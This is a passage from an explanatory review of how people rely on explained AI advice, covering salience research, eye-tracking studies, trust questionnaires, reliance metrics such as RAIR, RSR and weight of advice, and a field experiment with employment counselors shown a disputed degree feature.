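Saliency maps also don't show whether a feature counts for or against a prediction. Suppose a counselor would explain a high rating with +0.8 for age and −0.6 for the degree, which counts against it, but the display shows +0.8 and +0.6. If we compare only the sizes, the similarity of the two explanations is 1. If we include the signs, it drops to 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. Yang and colleagues think the theory can be extended to tables but say this needs further research. An extension that ignored signs would miss every conflict like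 the one over the degree, where the two explanations give a feature opposite signs.

### Does a feature that stands out get too much weight?

Psychologists call something salient when it draws more attention than its surroundings do. In the 1970s, Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske studied whether salience changes people's judgments about causes. Fiske and Taylor (2020), in *Social Cognition evolves*, recall an early experiment in which observers sat in different places to watch the same conversation between two people. Some observers faced one speaker, some faced the other, and some could see both equally well, according to Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error*. Observers who faced one speaker thought that speaker had influenced the conversation more. In a 1978 review, Taylor and Fiske concluded that people often name causes without much thought, choosing whatever plausible cause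 has caught their attention.

Researchers later ran experiments to find out why this effect occurs. Fiske, Kenny and Taylor (1982), in *Structural models for the mediation of salience effects on attribution*, found it implausible that people simply remember more of what they saw of the salient person. Their data were consistent with a narrower version, in which people better remember whatever seems causally relevant. *Illusory Causation* (2002) reports four studies suggesting that the effect begins earlier, when people first take in the scene.

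Research on videotaped confessions also supports an early, perceptual origin. Viewers tend to judge a confession as more voluntary when the camera is on the suspect than when it is on the interrogator. In *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions*, some viewers pictured the victim while watching, which uses the same mental resources as seeing, and others rehearsed an eight-digit number. Only picturing the victim disrupted the bias, as the researchers had predicted. In *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter, Beers and colleagues (2002) found that the bias persisted despite deliberation, a warning beforehand and instructions to attend to what the suspect was saying.

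If feature displays work the same way, warning counselors about them would not be enough. But a row of text is different from a face in the center of one's view, so a visual bias may not carry over to reading.

Wan and colleagues apply the salience research to explanations. They propose that a displayed feature stands out most when it contradicts a strong belief, and that it then draws attention away from other relevant features. They call the result causal overattribution, meaning that the person gives the feature too much causal weight. They add that dealing with the conflict takes mental effort, which can also harm the decision. In the invented case above, the counselor might spend a minute on the degree, which adds 0.04 to the prediction, and hardly think about age, which adds 0.14.

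The hypothesis does not specify in which direction extra weight on a disputed feature will shift a judgment. In the seating experiment, more weight could only mean crediting a speaker with more influence, but a disputed feature can count in either direction. One counselor might give the degree too much weight by starting to see it as a serious obstacle, and keep the high rating. Another might give it too much weight by dwelling on how well graduates usually do, and lower the rating.

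Fiske and Taylor's later work suggests that the outcome could also be better than Wan and colleagues expect. Fiske and Taylor came to see people as "motivated tacticians", who take shortcuts when those seem good enough and think harder when something doesn't fit or matters to them. In Fiske's dissertation study, participants formed impressions of 16 people from photographs. They spent longer looking at negative or extreme behavior and gave it more weight. A surprising plus sign might likewise make a counselor look more closely. This would help if the counselor rechecked the whole case, but not if they spent all the extra effort on the degree.

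### Attention inferred from behavior

Finding out where people direct their effort requires some record of attention, which most studies of explanations lack. Wan and colleagues inferred attention from counselors' decisions by comparing cases in which the explanation showed the degree with cases in which it would have shown it. But decisions could also differ if counselors read every row with equal care and then formed a lower opinion of the model.

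Viewing time indicates attention somewhat more directly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analyzed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. When the suggestion agreed with their first choice, they made the final choice in 54% of the time they took when it disagreed.

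In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. It was also in the easiest task of the set, and the AI had agreed with the first choice of everyone who was shown it.

These results suggest that people can miss a conflict over a feature when they agree with the model's conclusion. A counselor who would have rated the candidate high anyway because of age has little reason to read the explanation as far as the degree. Spillner and colleagues did not test this, since they recorded disagreement about outcomes but not about individual features.

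One study compared ways of presenting the same kind of information. People spent 1.9 times as long on their final choice with colored highlighting in the data table as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written description. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the odds of switching to its suggestion were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart and 6.5 times as high with the text. Highlighting had no clear effect on switching.

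Text takes longer to read, so longer reading times don't show that people switched because they paid more attention. The bar charts and texts were also part of a second round of the study, which used a different model, so some of the differences may come from that change.

### Attention measured with eye trackers

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye trackers to record where 16 hospital staff looked and for how long. Most of the staff planned shifts as part of their job. Each participant reviewed six suggested changes to a shift plan with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. When there were reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

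This is the closest direct evidence that explanations draw attention away from the rest of a case. Some of the shift was unavoidable, because the reasons were printed next to the advice and took time to read. The shift also made little difference to decisions. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without.

The reasons in that study were not feature attributions, and the researchers did not compare them with anyone's beliefs. To test causal overattribution directly, researchers would have to ask people beforehand what they believe about each feature, then track their gaze row by row, with and without the disputed feature shown. They would also need to record how much of the case file people read.

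An explanation can also lead people to recheck the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 people with clinical training judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong in six of the 24 cases. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and described what to look for there. When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for the others. They also spent longer on the X-ray, 5.12 seconds compared with 4.26.

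Participants with the card were slower overall, but the X-ray's share of their decision time stayed about the same, so they did not neglect anything else in favor of the image. Han and colleagues caution that more switching may reflect uncertainty as well as checking, and that gaze doesn't show what people understood. Still, the contrast with the nurse study suggests that the content of an explanation matters. The card referred participants to something else they could look at, whereas a line such as "reduction of overstaffing" does not.

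People may also react to bad advice without turning to the explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, observed 19 intensive care physicians treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. A screen recommended drug doses and showed four kinds of explanation at once, including one that ranked features by importance. When the recommended doses were unsafe, physicians' eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times per scenario, compared with 704 when the doses were safe. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

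Of the four kinds of explanation, physicians looked most at the training examples, at 6.1 times the rate expected by chance given how much of their view the examples took up. They looked least at the feature ranking, at 3.3 times the chance rate. But when they rated usefulness from 0 to 4, they gave the training examples 1.4 and explanations in general 3.2. Across the four kinds, their ratings did not correlate with how often they had looked. Asking counselors whether they found a displayed degree useful would therefore be a poor way to measure how much attention they had paid to it.

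## How are trust and reliance measured?

People's opinion of a model may not predict whether they follow its advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their behavior when incentives were involved.

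Researchers often collect questionnaire answers as well as decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that used people's decisions to measure whether they relied on a model appropriately, following it when it was right and overriding it when it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 also collected some kind of self-report.

### What the questionnaires ask

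In trust questionnaires, people rate statements, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The statements vary a good deal between studies. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked only about competence, for example whether the AI was good at estimating car prices. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, asked how willing people would be to rely on the system for later decisions, which they call intended reliance.

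Labels for the same measure also vary. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a scale that combines beliefs about a system with intentions to use it, and called the result "trust". A later write-up of the same study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), calls it "subjective reliance" and reports the same correlation with behavior.

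Whether explanations appear to improve people's view of a system can depend on how the question is worded. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested several ways of supporting people who were making meal-planning decisions for diabetes. Among the 18 participants who saw text explanations, ratings of the system's reliability rose from 4.72 to 5.56. Their trust ratings fell from 5.17 to 4.89, a change small enough to be due to chance.

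Researchers usually check that people answer a scale's items consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was a high 0.89 in Schemmer and colleagues' study, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. But the statements may still not capture whatever makes someone accept one recommendation and reject the next. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites further criticisms, including that self-reports are open to bias and that people misinterpret the items.

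The timing of these scales is a bigger problem when a person disagrees with the model about a particular feature. Participants fill in most of the scales once, after the last case, so each person gives a single score. A counselor who accepts how the model uses age but rejects how it uses degrees has to combine both judgments in one rating. The score also doesn't show whether the trust is deserved, since 6 out of 7 is reasonable for a good model but too high for a bad one. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

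Confidence ratings are collected case by case. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how confident they felt in each decision before and after the advice, and Wan and colleagues also collected confidence ratings from the employment counselors. But these ratings measure people's confidence in their own decisions, which can rise when a model repeats their mistake. In Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, people whose confidence rose more tended to adopt correct advice more often, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice.

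### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

An invented example helps compare the behavioral measures. A counselor judges whether each of 100 candidates will stay unemployed for a year or more, then sees the model's answer and decides again. The counselor's first answer is right in 60 cases and the model's in 75.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the counselor does next |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | Keeps the right answer in all 45 |
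| Only the model | 30 | Switches in 18, keeps the wrong answer in 12 |
| Only the counselor | 15 | Keeps the right answer in 9, switches in 6 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the wrong answer in all 10 |

The final decisions are right in 45 + 18 + 9 = 72 cases.

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the model's answer. The counselor and the model agree from the start in 55 cases, including the ten in which both are wrong, because there are only two options. Adding the 24 switches gives an agreement rate of 79%. A counselor who never looked at the model's answers would still score 55%, so a high agreement rate does not necessarily show heavy reliance.

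The switch rate counts only the cases in which people changed their first answer to match the AI's. Researchers divide that count by different totals, so switch rates from different papers are comparable only if the denominators match. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) divides by all cases, which gives 24 out of 100 here. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the rate as a share of the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, which gives 24 out of 45, or 53%.

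When people give a number instead of choosing an option, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a counselor first puts a candidate's risk at 30%, the model estimates 50%, and the counselor settles on 35%, the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. Zero means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the group adopted the advice and half ignored it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* notes that people often discount advice more when it is further from their first judgment, although clinicians in one study moved toward an algorithm's estimates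 even when they strongly disagreed at first.

An employment service could calculate all of these measures without knowing who found work. This is convenient because the outcome isn't known for a year and may depend on help the counselor arranges in the meantime. But it also means the measures can't show whether following the model was a good idea.

### When was it right to follow the model?

Once the outcomes are known, researchers usually measure reliance separately for the cases the model got wrong and those it got right. The model is wrong in 25 of the 100 cases, and the counselor ends up with the same wrong answer in 16 of them, an overreliance rate of 64%. The model is right in the other 75, and the counselor rejects its answer in 12 of them, an underreliance rate of 16%.

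Ten of those 16 cases are a strange sort of overreliance, since the counselor had already made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt correct advice after an initial error:

RAIR = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice = 18/30 = 60%

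Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer against wrong advice:

RSR = correct first answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice = 9/15 = 60%

Someone who always knew which answer to choose would score 100% on both measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and assigned ten to this approach and ten to the older one. The other two used a scheme that names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and sorts them by whether the advice helped or harmed.

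Now suppose the service adds an explanation. The counselor switches to the model's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where only the model is right, but keeps their own answer in only 6 of the 15 cases where only the counselor is right.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 75% |
| Agreement rate | 79% | 88% |
| Switch rate (45 disagreements) | 53% | 73% |
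| Adopts correct advice after an error (RAIR) | 60% | 80% |
| Keeps a correct answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 60% | 40% |

The explanation makes the counselor 20 percentage points more likely to switch both when the model is right (from 60% to 80%) and when it is wrong (from 40% to 60%). It has made the model more persuasive without making the counselor better at telling when the model is right. Accuracy improves only because the model is right in twice as many of the disagreements as the counselor. If those numbers were reversed, the same changes in switching would have lowered accuracy by three points. Researchers who reported only accuracy would therefore conclude that the explanation had succeeded, and would miss that it had increased switching equally in both cases.

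Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The researchers detected no difference between the effect of explanations on following right advice and their effect on following wrong advice, and they warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the ratios moved in opposite directions. People who saw explanations with examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw explanations based on features, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

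Schemmer and colleagues applied their ratios to an experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's answer, and half also saw the words LIME had picked out. The model was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could be chance. The researchers argue that people were therefore not just following the model more often. That may be right, but with standard errors of about three points in each group, the data are also compatible with a fall in RSR of about ten points.

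The ratios also show what it takes to reach complementary performance, in which a person and a model together decide better than either would alone. To beat the model, Schemmer and colleagues point out, the person must rescue more cases by holding firm than they lose by rejecting correct advice:

RSR × (cases only the person gets right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases only the model gets right)

Without the explanation, the counselor corrects 0.6 × 15 = 9 of the model's errors but overturns 0.4 × 30 = 12 of its correct answers, so the pair's accuracy is three points below the model's 75%. With the explanation, the counselor corrects six errors and overturns six correct answers, so the pair only matches the model. The service could have had the same accuracy by using the model alone, without the explanation or the counselor's vote.

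Researchers sometimes publish the counts needed for these ratios without calculating them. In Chen and colleagues' diabetes study, the model was wrong on 203 occasions when the participant's first answer was right, and the participant stayed right on 109 of them, an RSR of 54%. The model was right on 481 occasions when the first answer was wrong, and participants corrected themselves on 200 of them, a RAIR of 42%. These data are also noisy. Participants changed 62 of 1,193 right answers to wrong ones when the model was right, so people do not change their answers only to follow the model.

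To learn how a disputed feature affects reliance, researchers would have to calculate both ratios separately for cases with and without a conflict. This quickly leaves few cases in each group. If 4 of the 15 cases that only the counselor gets right involve graduates, a single decision changes the RSR for graduates by 25 percentage points.

### What could a careful decision-maker have achieved?

Whether the counselor relies on the model too much depends on the definition of overreliance, and Figliè and colleagues list three in use. The first is accepting advice more often than the model is right, which the counselor does, agreeing with the model in 79% of cases although it is right in 75%. The second is accepting wrong advice more often than right advice, which the counselor doesn't do (accepting 64% of wrong advice and 84% of right advice). The third makes the same comparison only for cases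 in which the person's first answer differs from the advice, and the counselor doesn't overrely by this definition either (40% compared with 60%).

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a more basic objection to judging people by whether the model turned out to be right. People deciding a case can only go by probabilities. If a model is right in nine out of ten similar cases, following it is sensible even in the one it gets wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an imagined rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the model's advice, knows how often each is right in such circumstances, and picks the one more likely to be right.

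Two scores mark out the range. The baseline is what this decision-maker would get from always following the same source, whichever is better. In the example that is the model, at 75%. The benchmark is what they would get by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr(final decision = model's answer | model's answer ≠ person's first answer)

which is the switch rate among disagreements. The appropriate level is the rational decision-maker's own γ.

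Suppose for now that the files contain enough information to tell who is right in every disagreement. The rational decision-maker then gets everything right except the ten cases in which both first answers are wrong, so the benchmark is 90%. This decision-maker sides with the model in 30 of the 45 disagreements, a reliance level of 67%. The counselor's level of 53% is therefore too low, although the same behavior counted as overreliance under the first definition on Figliè and colleagues' list. With the explanation, the counselor's level rises to 73%, which is too high.

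Guo and colleagues then split the gap between the person and the benchmark into two parts by asking how well the rational decision-maker would do if forced to switch exactly as often as the person did. The amount by which that result falls short of the benchmark is reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The rest of the gap is discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases.

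| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90% | 90% |
| Best possible with the counselor's number of switches | 84% | 87% |
| Counselor's accuracy | 72% | 75% |
| Reliance loss | 6 points | 3 points |
| Discrimination loss | 12 points | 12 points |

To compare studies, Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 15 points here. Even without that step, the losses show that the whole gain came from the counselor switching a better number of times, with no improvement in choosing when to switch.

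The result depends heavily on how much information the files contain. If nothing in them separates the 30 cases that only the model gets right from the 15 that only the counselor gets right, the best policy is to follow the model every time. The benchmark then falls to 75%, which the counselor with the explanation already reaches. Real cases lie between this version and the optimistic one, which treats the observed outcomes as knowable. Estimating the benchmark is difficult because almost every file is different. Guo and colleagues used the optimistic version for their main calculations and checked their conclusions with a second method that groups similar cases.

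Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to follow the AI too often. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed it more than they should have, but found that this reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline. This made complementary performance almost impossible, whatever explanation people saw.

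In this framework, an explanation has no value to the rational decision-maker, who already knows how cases, advice and outcomes are related, because software computes it from the case and the model. Its value to real people must come from helping them use information that they would otherwise miss or misjudge. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) separates three quantities: the best performance that anyone could achieve with the explanation, the part of its potential value that people's own decisions do not already capture, and the change in decisions when real people receive it. An experiment that compares people with and without explanations estimates only the third, so a disappointing result could mean either that the explanation held nothing useful or that people failed to use it.

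### Does asking for a first answer change the second?

The switch rate, both ratios and Guo and colleagues' reliance level all require a first answer, given before the person sees the model's output. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 collected one. When a counselor sees the rating on screen with the file, nobody records what the counselor would have decided alone. The office's records show when a counselor overrode the rating, but not whether a counselor who accepted it changed their mind or would have made the same decision anyway.

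Asking for a first answer also changes the task, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. People who have already worked through a case are better prepared to spot bad advice, but they may also become attached to their answer and be less open to good advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this attachment contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording an independent judgment before people see the explanation, so that they don't follow the AI too readily. If this safeguard works, studies that ask for a first answer can't neutrally measure how people behave without giving one.

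The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed tested this directly. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the model's recommendation with the question, while the other made a prediction first and then revised it. The original researchers found no clear differences in accuracy between the groups. But Guo and colleagues found that the groups' baselines and benchmarks differed, and they question whether the groups were as similar as they looked.

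Researchers who don't collect a first answer can give some people no advice and compare the groups, which shows the average effect of the advice but not which decisions it changed. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on cases that people decided alone and using it to predict what a participant's first answer would have been. Any errors in those predictions would carry over into the ratios.

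### Can trust explain why people adopt wrong advice?

Matschak and colleagues used questionnaires and participants' decisions to find out why explanations might do harm. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received advice from a model, and 102 also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the advice was wrong half the time. They counted how often each person switched from a correct first answer to follow wrong advice, which happened about once per person on average.

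A survey after the last car asked how transparent the AI had seemed, how competent, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated a set of linked regressions to divide the relation between perceived transparency and adopting wrong advice into separate paths. This is mediation analysis. The strength of an indirect path is the product of its steps:

| Path from perceived transparency to adopting wrong advice | Estimate |
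|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted less of its wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with adopting more wrong advice. These indirect paths, through trust and responsibility, outweighed the direct one. There were no such opposing paths between perceived transparency and adopting correct advice.

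The figures in the table are about how transparent people found the AI, which the researchers measured but did not assign, so they do not establish that explanations have two opposite effects on people. The researchers did assign the explanations, which raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192). Multiplying that by the total of 0.173 gives an effect of explanations through transparency of about 0.03. The simple correlation between receiving an explanation and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

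Random assignment supports the first step, from explanation to perceived transparency. The later steps require assuming that nothing else influences both people's survey answers and their decisions. Someone who generally likes technology might find the AI transparent, call it competent and follow its advice, without any of these causing the others. Participants also answered the survey after making all their decisions, so those who had followed the AI a lot may have called it competent to justify having done so.

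The protective direct path is especially uncertain. Before adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent adopted wrong advice slightly more often, with a correlation of +0.139. The association turns negative only after adjusting for trust and responsibility. This adjustment can uncover a real effect, but it can also create a false one, as adjusting for earlier unemployment did in the example of graduates with a health problem. The outcome was also a count rather than a ratio like RSR, so people with more correct first answers had more opportunities to abandon one.

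Matschak and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives, including one in which trust and responsibility influence each other. That alternative fitted only marginally worse. They did not use either alternative to test whether following the AI leads people to trust it. To establish that the effect works through trust, researchers would have to change trust separately, perhaps by showing some participants a record of the AI's mistakes, and measure it before people decide. They could do the same for responsibility with the message "Final decision authority remains with you," which Matschak and colleagues suggest as a safeguard.

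### Stated trust and behavior in two 2026 studies

Warren and colleagues compared the two more directly. Their 208 participants each checked eight factual claims with an AI that was wrong about half of them. In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false, but people read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. Their agreement with the AI would have shown mostly that both had reached the same conclusion from the same documents. The researchers therefore had participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so that they had to judge the AI.

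Participants followed 73% of the AI's correct predictions and 36% of its wrong ones. Those who said they trusted the AI more followed it more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so trust scores account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. The correlation combines right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't measure whether people with more trust followed the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Neither trust nor how often people followed the AI differed detectably among those who saw explanations of the verdict, explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and no explanation.

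The paper also gives the correlation within each of these groups, and all three are negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. The overall correlation could then be positive only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and reliance, which they did not. A sign error seems the most likely explanation, but the 0.425 remains somewhat uncertain until someone corrects the figures.

The survey answers also predicted behavior other than following the AI. People with higher trust more often said they had used its explanations (a correlation of 0.26), and people with lower trust more often said they had used the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

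Röber and colleagues measured trust through behavior alone, without a questionnaire. In their study, 236 people estimated house prices with a model's help. Some saw SHAP scores, and others saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the model to predict another price. The counterfactuals gave either a single set of values or a range for each feature. In the final round of 30 houses, participants chose whether they or the model should make the estimate, and a better score improved their chance of winning a gift card.

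People who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. SHAP scores and single-value counterfactuals made no significant difference. Röber and colleagues call choosing the model "demonstrated trust", but a second result suggests that the choice can reflect a lack of information instead. For the half of the houses where they hid three of the ten features, the difference between the groups disappeared, and every group chose the model most of the time. People who know too little to make their own estimate have a good reason to use the model's, even if they don't trust it.

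This design doesn't require participants to give a first answer, but the two ratios can't be calculated because nobody recorded what participants would have estimated for the houses they left to the model. Errors tended to be larger when participants relied on themselves, but Röber and colleagues say a further experiment that varies the model's accuracy would be needed to find out whether the extra reliance was justified.

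## What happened when employment counselors saw the disputed feature?

Wan and colleagues could compare counselors' decisions with what later happened to the candidates in their field experiment at the employment service. Six job centers took part from October 2019 to June 2020. The researchers randomly chose three, with 79 counselors, to use software that explained the model's ratings (the treated centers). The other three, with 77 counselors, used the same software without explanations (the control centers).

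When a candidate registered, usually face to face, the counselor ran the model and saw its rating and the probability behind it. Internal rules also required the counselor to look at an older model's rating (Wan et al., 2022). At the treated centers, an extra panel listed six SHAP features and how each affected the risk. The counselor then kept or changed the rating and gave a confidence score from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on which candidates had become long-term unemployed.

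### How the researchers found the conflict

Wan and colleagues inferred what the counselors believed about degrees instead of asking them. They used LASSO, a kind of regression that penalizes large coefficients so that only a short list of features remains. They used only data from the control centers, where explanations could not have affected what counselors did.

One regression predicted the model's rating from the candidate's features. Another predicted whether the counselor lowered, kept or raised that rating. Each ended up with nine features, and these are the main ones:

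| Feature | Model predicts long-term unemployment | Counselor lowers rating | Counselor raises rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | +0.127 | +0.464 | −0.389 |
| Social integration subsidy | +1.163 | – | – |
| Over 56 | +0.518 | – | – |
| Left last job by mutual agreement | +0.347 | – | – |
| Has a personal employment plan | – | +0.196 | −0.065 |
| Was a student | – | +0.099 | −0.037 |

A dash means that the regression dropped the feature. A degree made the model more likely to predict long-term unemployment but made counselors more likely to lower the rating. Age was the only other feature on both lists, and its coefficients for the counselors were close to zero. The method was therefore very unlikely to find any conflict except the one over degrees.

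Of the five yes-or-no features, the degree has the smallest coefficient on the model's list but by far the largest on the counselors' list. The counselors' coefficients for a degree were 0.464 for lowering the rating and −0.075 for keeping it, so a degree multiplied the odds of lowering a rating rather than keeping it by e^(0.464 + 0.075), or about 1.7.

An override shows that the counselor's estimate was lower than the model's, but the counselor may still agree with the model about the direction of the effect. If the model adds five percentage points for a degree and a counselor thinks it should add one, the counselor will also tend to lower graduates' ratings, even though they disagree only about the size of the effect. The regression also pools all 77 control counselors, so the researchers had to assume that these counselors shared one belief and that counselors at the treated centers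 shared it too.

Counselors may also override a rating for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied caseworkers at the Swedish employment service, who decide whether job seekers enter a support program or search on their own. Some recorded that they had departed from the algorithm's recommendation because a job seeker had good chances of finding work. Those caseworkers picked people better than random assignment would have, although caseworkers' decisions overall matched need less well than the algorithm's. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other goals as well as making errors. If a high rating brings extra support, a counselor might lower a graduate's rating to save that support for someone else.

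### What happened to accuracy

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high-risk. For these, the panel could show a degree only as a reason to expect long unemployment. The researchers worked out which six features the control counselors would have seen, so they could compare similar cases at the two sets of centers, adjusting for the risk score and the quarter of the year.

The table gives the accuracy of final decisions in percentage points, relative to control-center cases in which the degree was not among the six features:

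| | Degree not among the six | Degree among the six |
|---|---|---|
| Control centers (no explanation) | 0 | +3.1 |
| Treated centers (explanation) | −3.5 | −10.8 |
| Difference | −3.5 | −13.9 |

Decisions at the treated centers were less accurate whether or not the panel included the degree, but the gap was 10.4 points larger when it did (standard error 3.0 points). This difference is the paper's central result. The full gap in cases with the degree was 13.9 points, but the researchers attribute only the extra 10.4 points to the disputed feature.

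These figures seem hard to reconcile with an earlier report on the same intervention, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), which found that explanations had a negligible effect on decision quality and slightly raised confidence. But averaging over all ratings could hide a loss confined to some high ratings. The 2021 report also came out too early to have used the outcome data from December of that year.

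A counselor can disagree with a high rating only by lowering it. Keeping it is right if the candidate becomes long-term unemployed, and lowering it is right if the candidate does not. Wan and colleagues ran a second regression that separated the two choices. Adding up its coefficients gives the following accuracies, relative to high ratings that control counselors kept in cases without the degree:

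| | Kept the rating | Lowered the rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no degree among the six | 0 | −43.3 | −43.3 |
| Control, degree among the six | −0.9 | −16.5 | −15.6 |
| Treated, no degree among the six | −2.4 | −41.0 | −38.6 |
| Treated, degree among the six | −8.2 | −35.7 | −27.5 |

The extra loss from showing the degree came mostly from overrides. It was 4.9 points for ratings that counselors kept, which could be chance, and 4.9 + 16.6 = 21.5 points for ratings that they lowered.

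It is tempting to conclude that the plus sign provoked counselors into rejecting good ratings. That is one possibility, but the same fall in the accuracy of overrides could come from counselors giving in to the model. Consider 100 invented graduates whom the model rates high, of whom 62 will become long-term unemployed:

| | No explanation | Explanation provokes | Explanation persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
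| Ratings lowered | 30 | 50 | 21 |
| Of these, right | 16 | 17 | 7 |
| Ratings kept | 70 | 50 | 79 |
| Of these, right | 48 | 29 | 48 |
| Accuracy of overrides | 53% | 34% | 33% |
| Accuracy of all decisions | 64% | 46% | 55% |

In the third column, counselors see the degree, insist that graduates do well, and lower 20 more ratings, 19 of them wrongly. In the last column, they start to doubt themselves and leave in place nine ratings that they would have been right to lower. The two groups' overrides are about equally inaccurate, but the first group underrelies on the model more than before, while the second overrelies on it more.

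Telling these apart would require knowing how often counselors overrode high ratings with and without the degree on the screen, which the paper doesn't report. The explanation may have changed which ratings counselors lowered, so the overrides at the two sets of centers may concern different kinds of candidates. This weakness affects the split into kept and lowered ratings, but not the overall figure of 10.4 points.

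### Did the counselors know something about graduates?

At the control centers, ratings that counselors lowered were right less often than those they kept, but the gap was much smaller when the degree was among the six features (15.6 points) than when it was not (43.3 points).

A lowered rating is right whenever the candidate avoids long-term unemployment, so these figures also show how often candidates became long-term unemployed. Among people whose ratings control counselors lowered, long-term unemployment was 26.8 points less common (43.3 − 16.5) in cases with the degree than in other cases with the same risk score. Among people whose ratings they kept, it was only 0.9 points less common. When these counselors lowered ratings in cases with the degree, they were choosing people with better prospects than those they chose in other cases.

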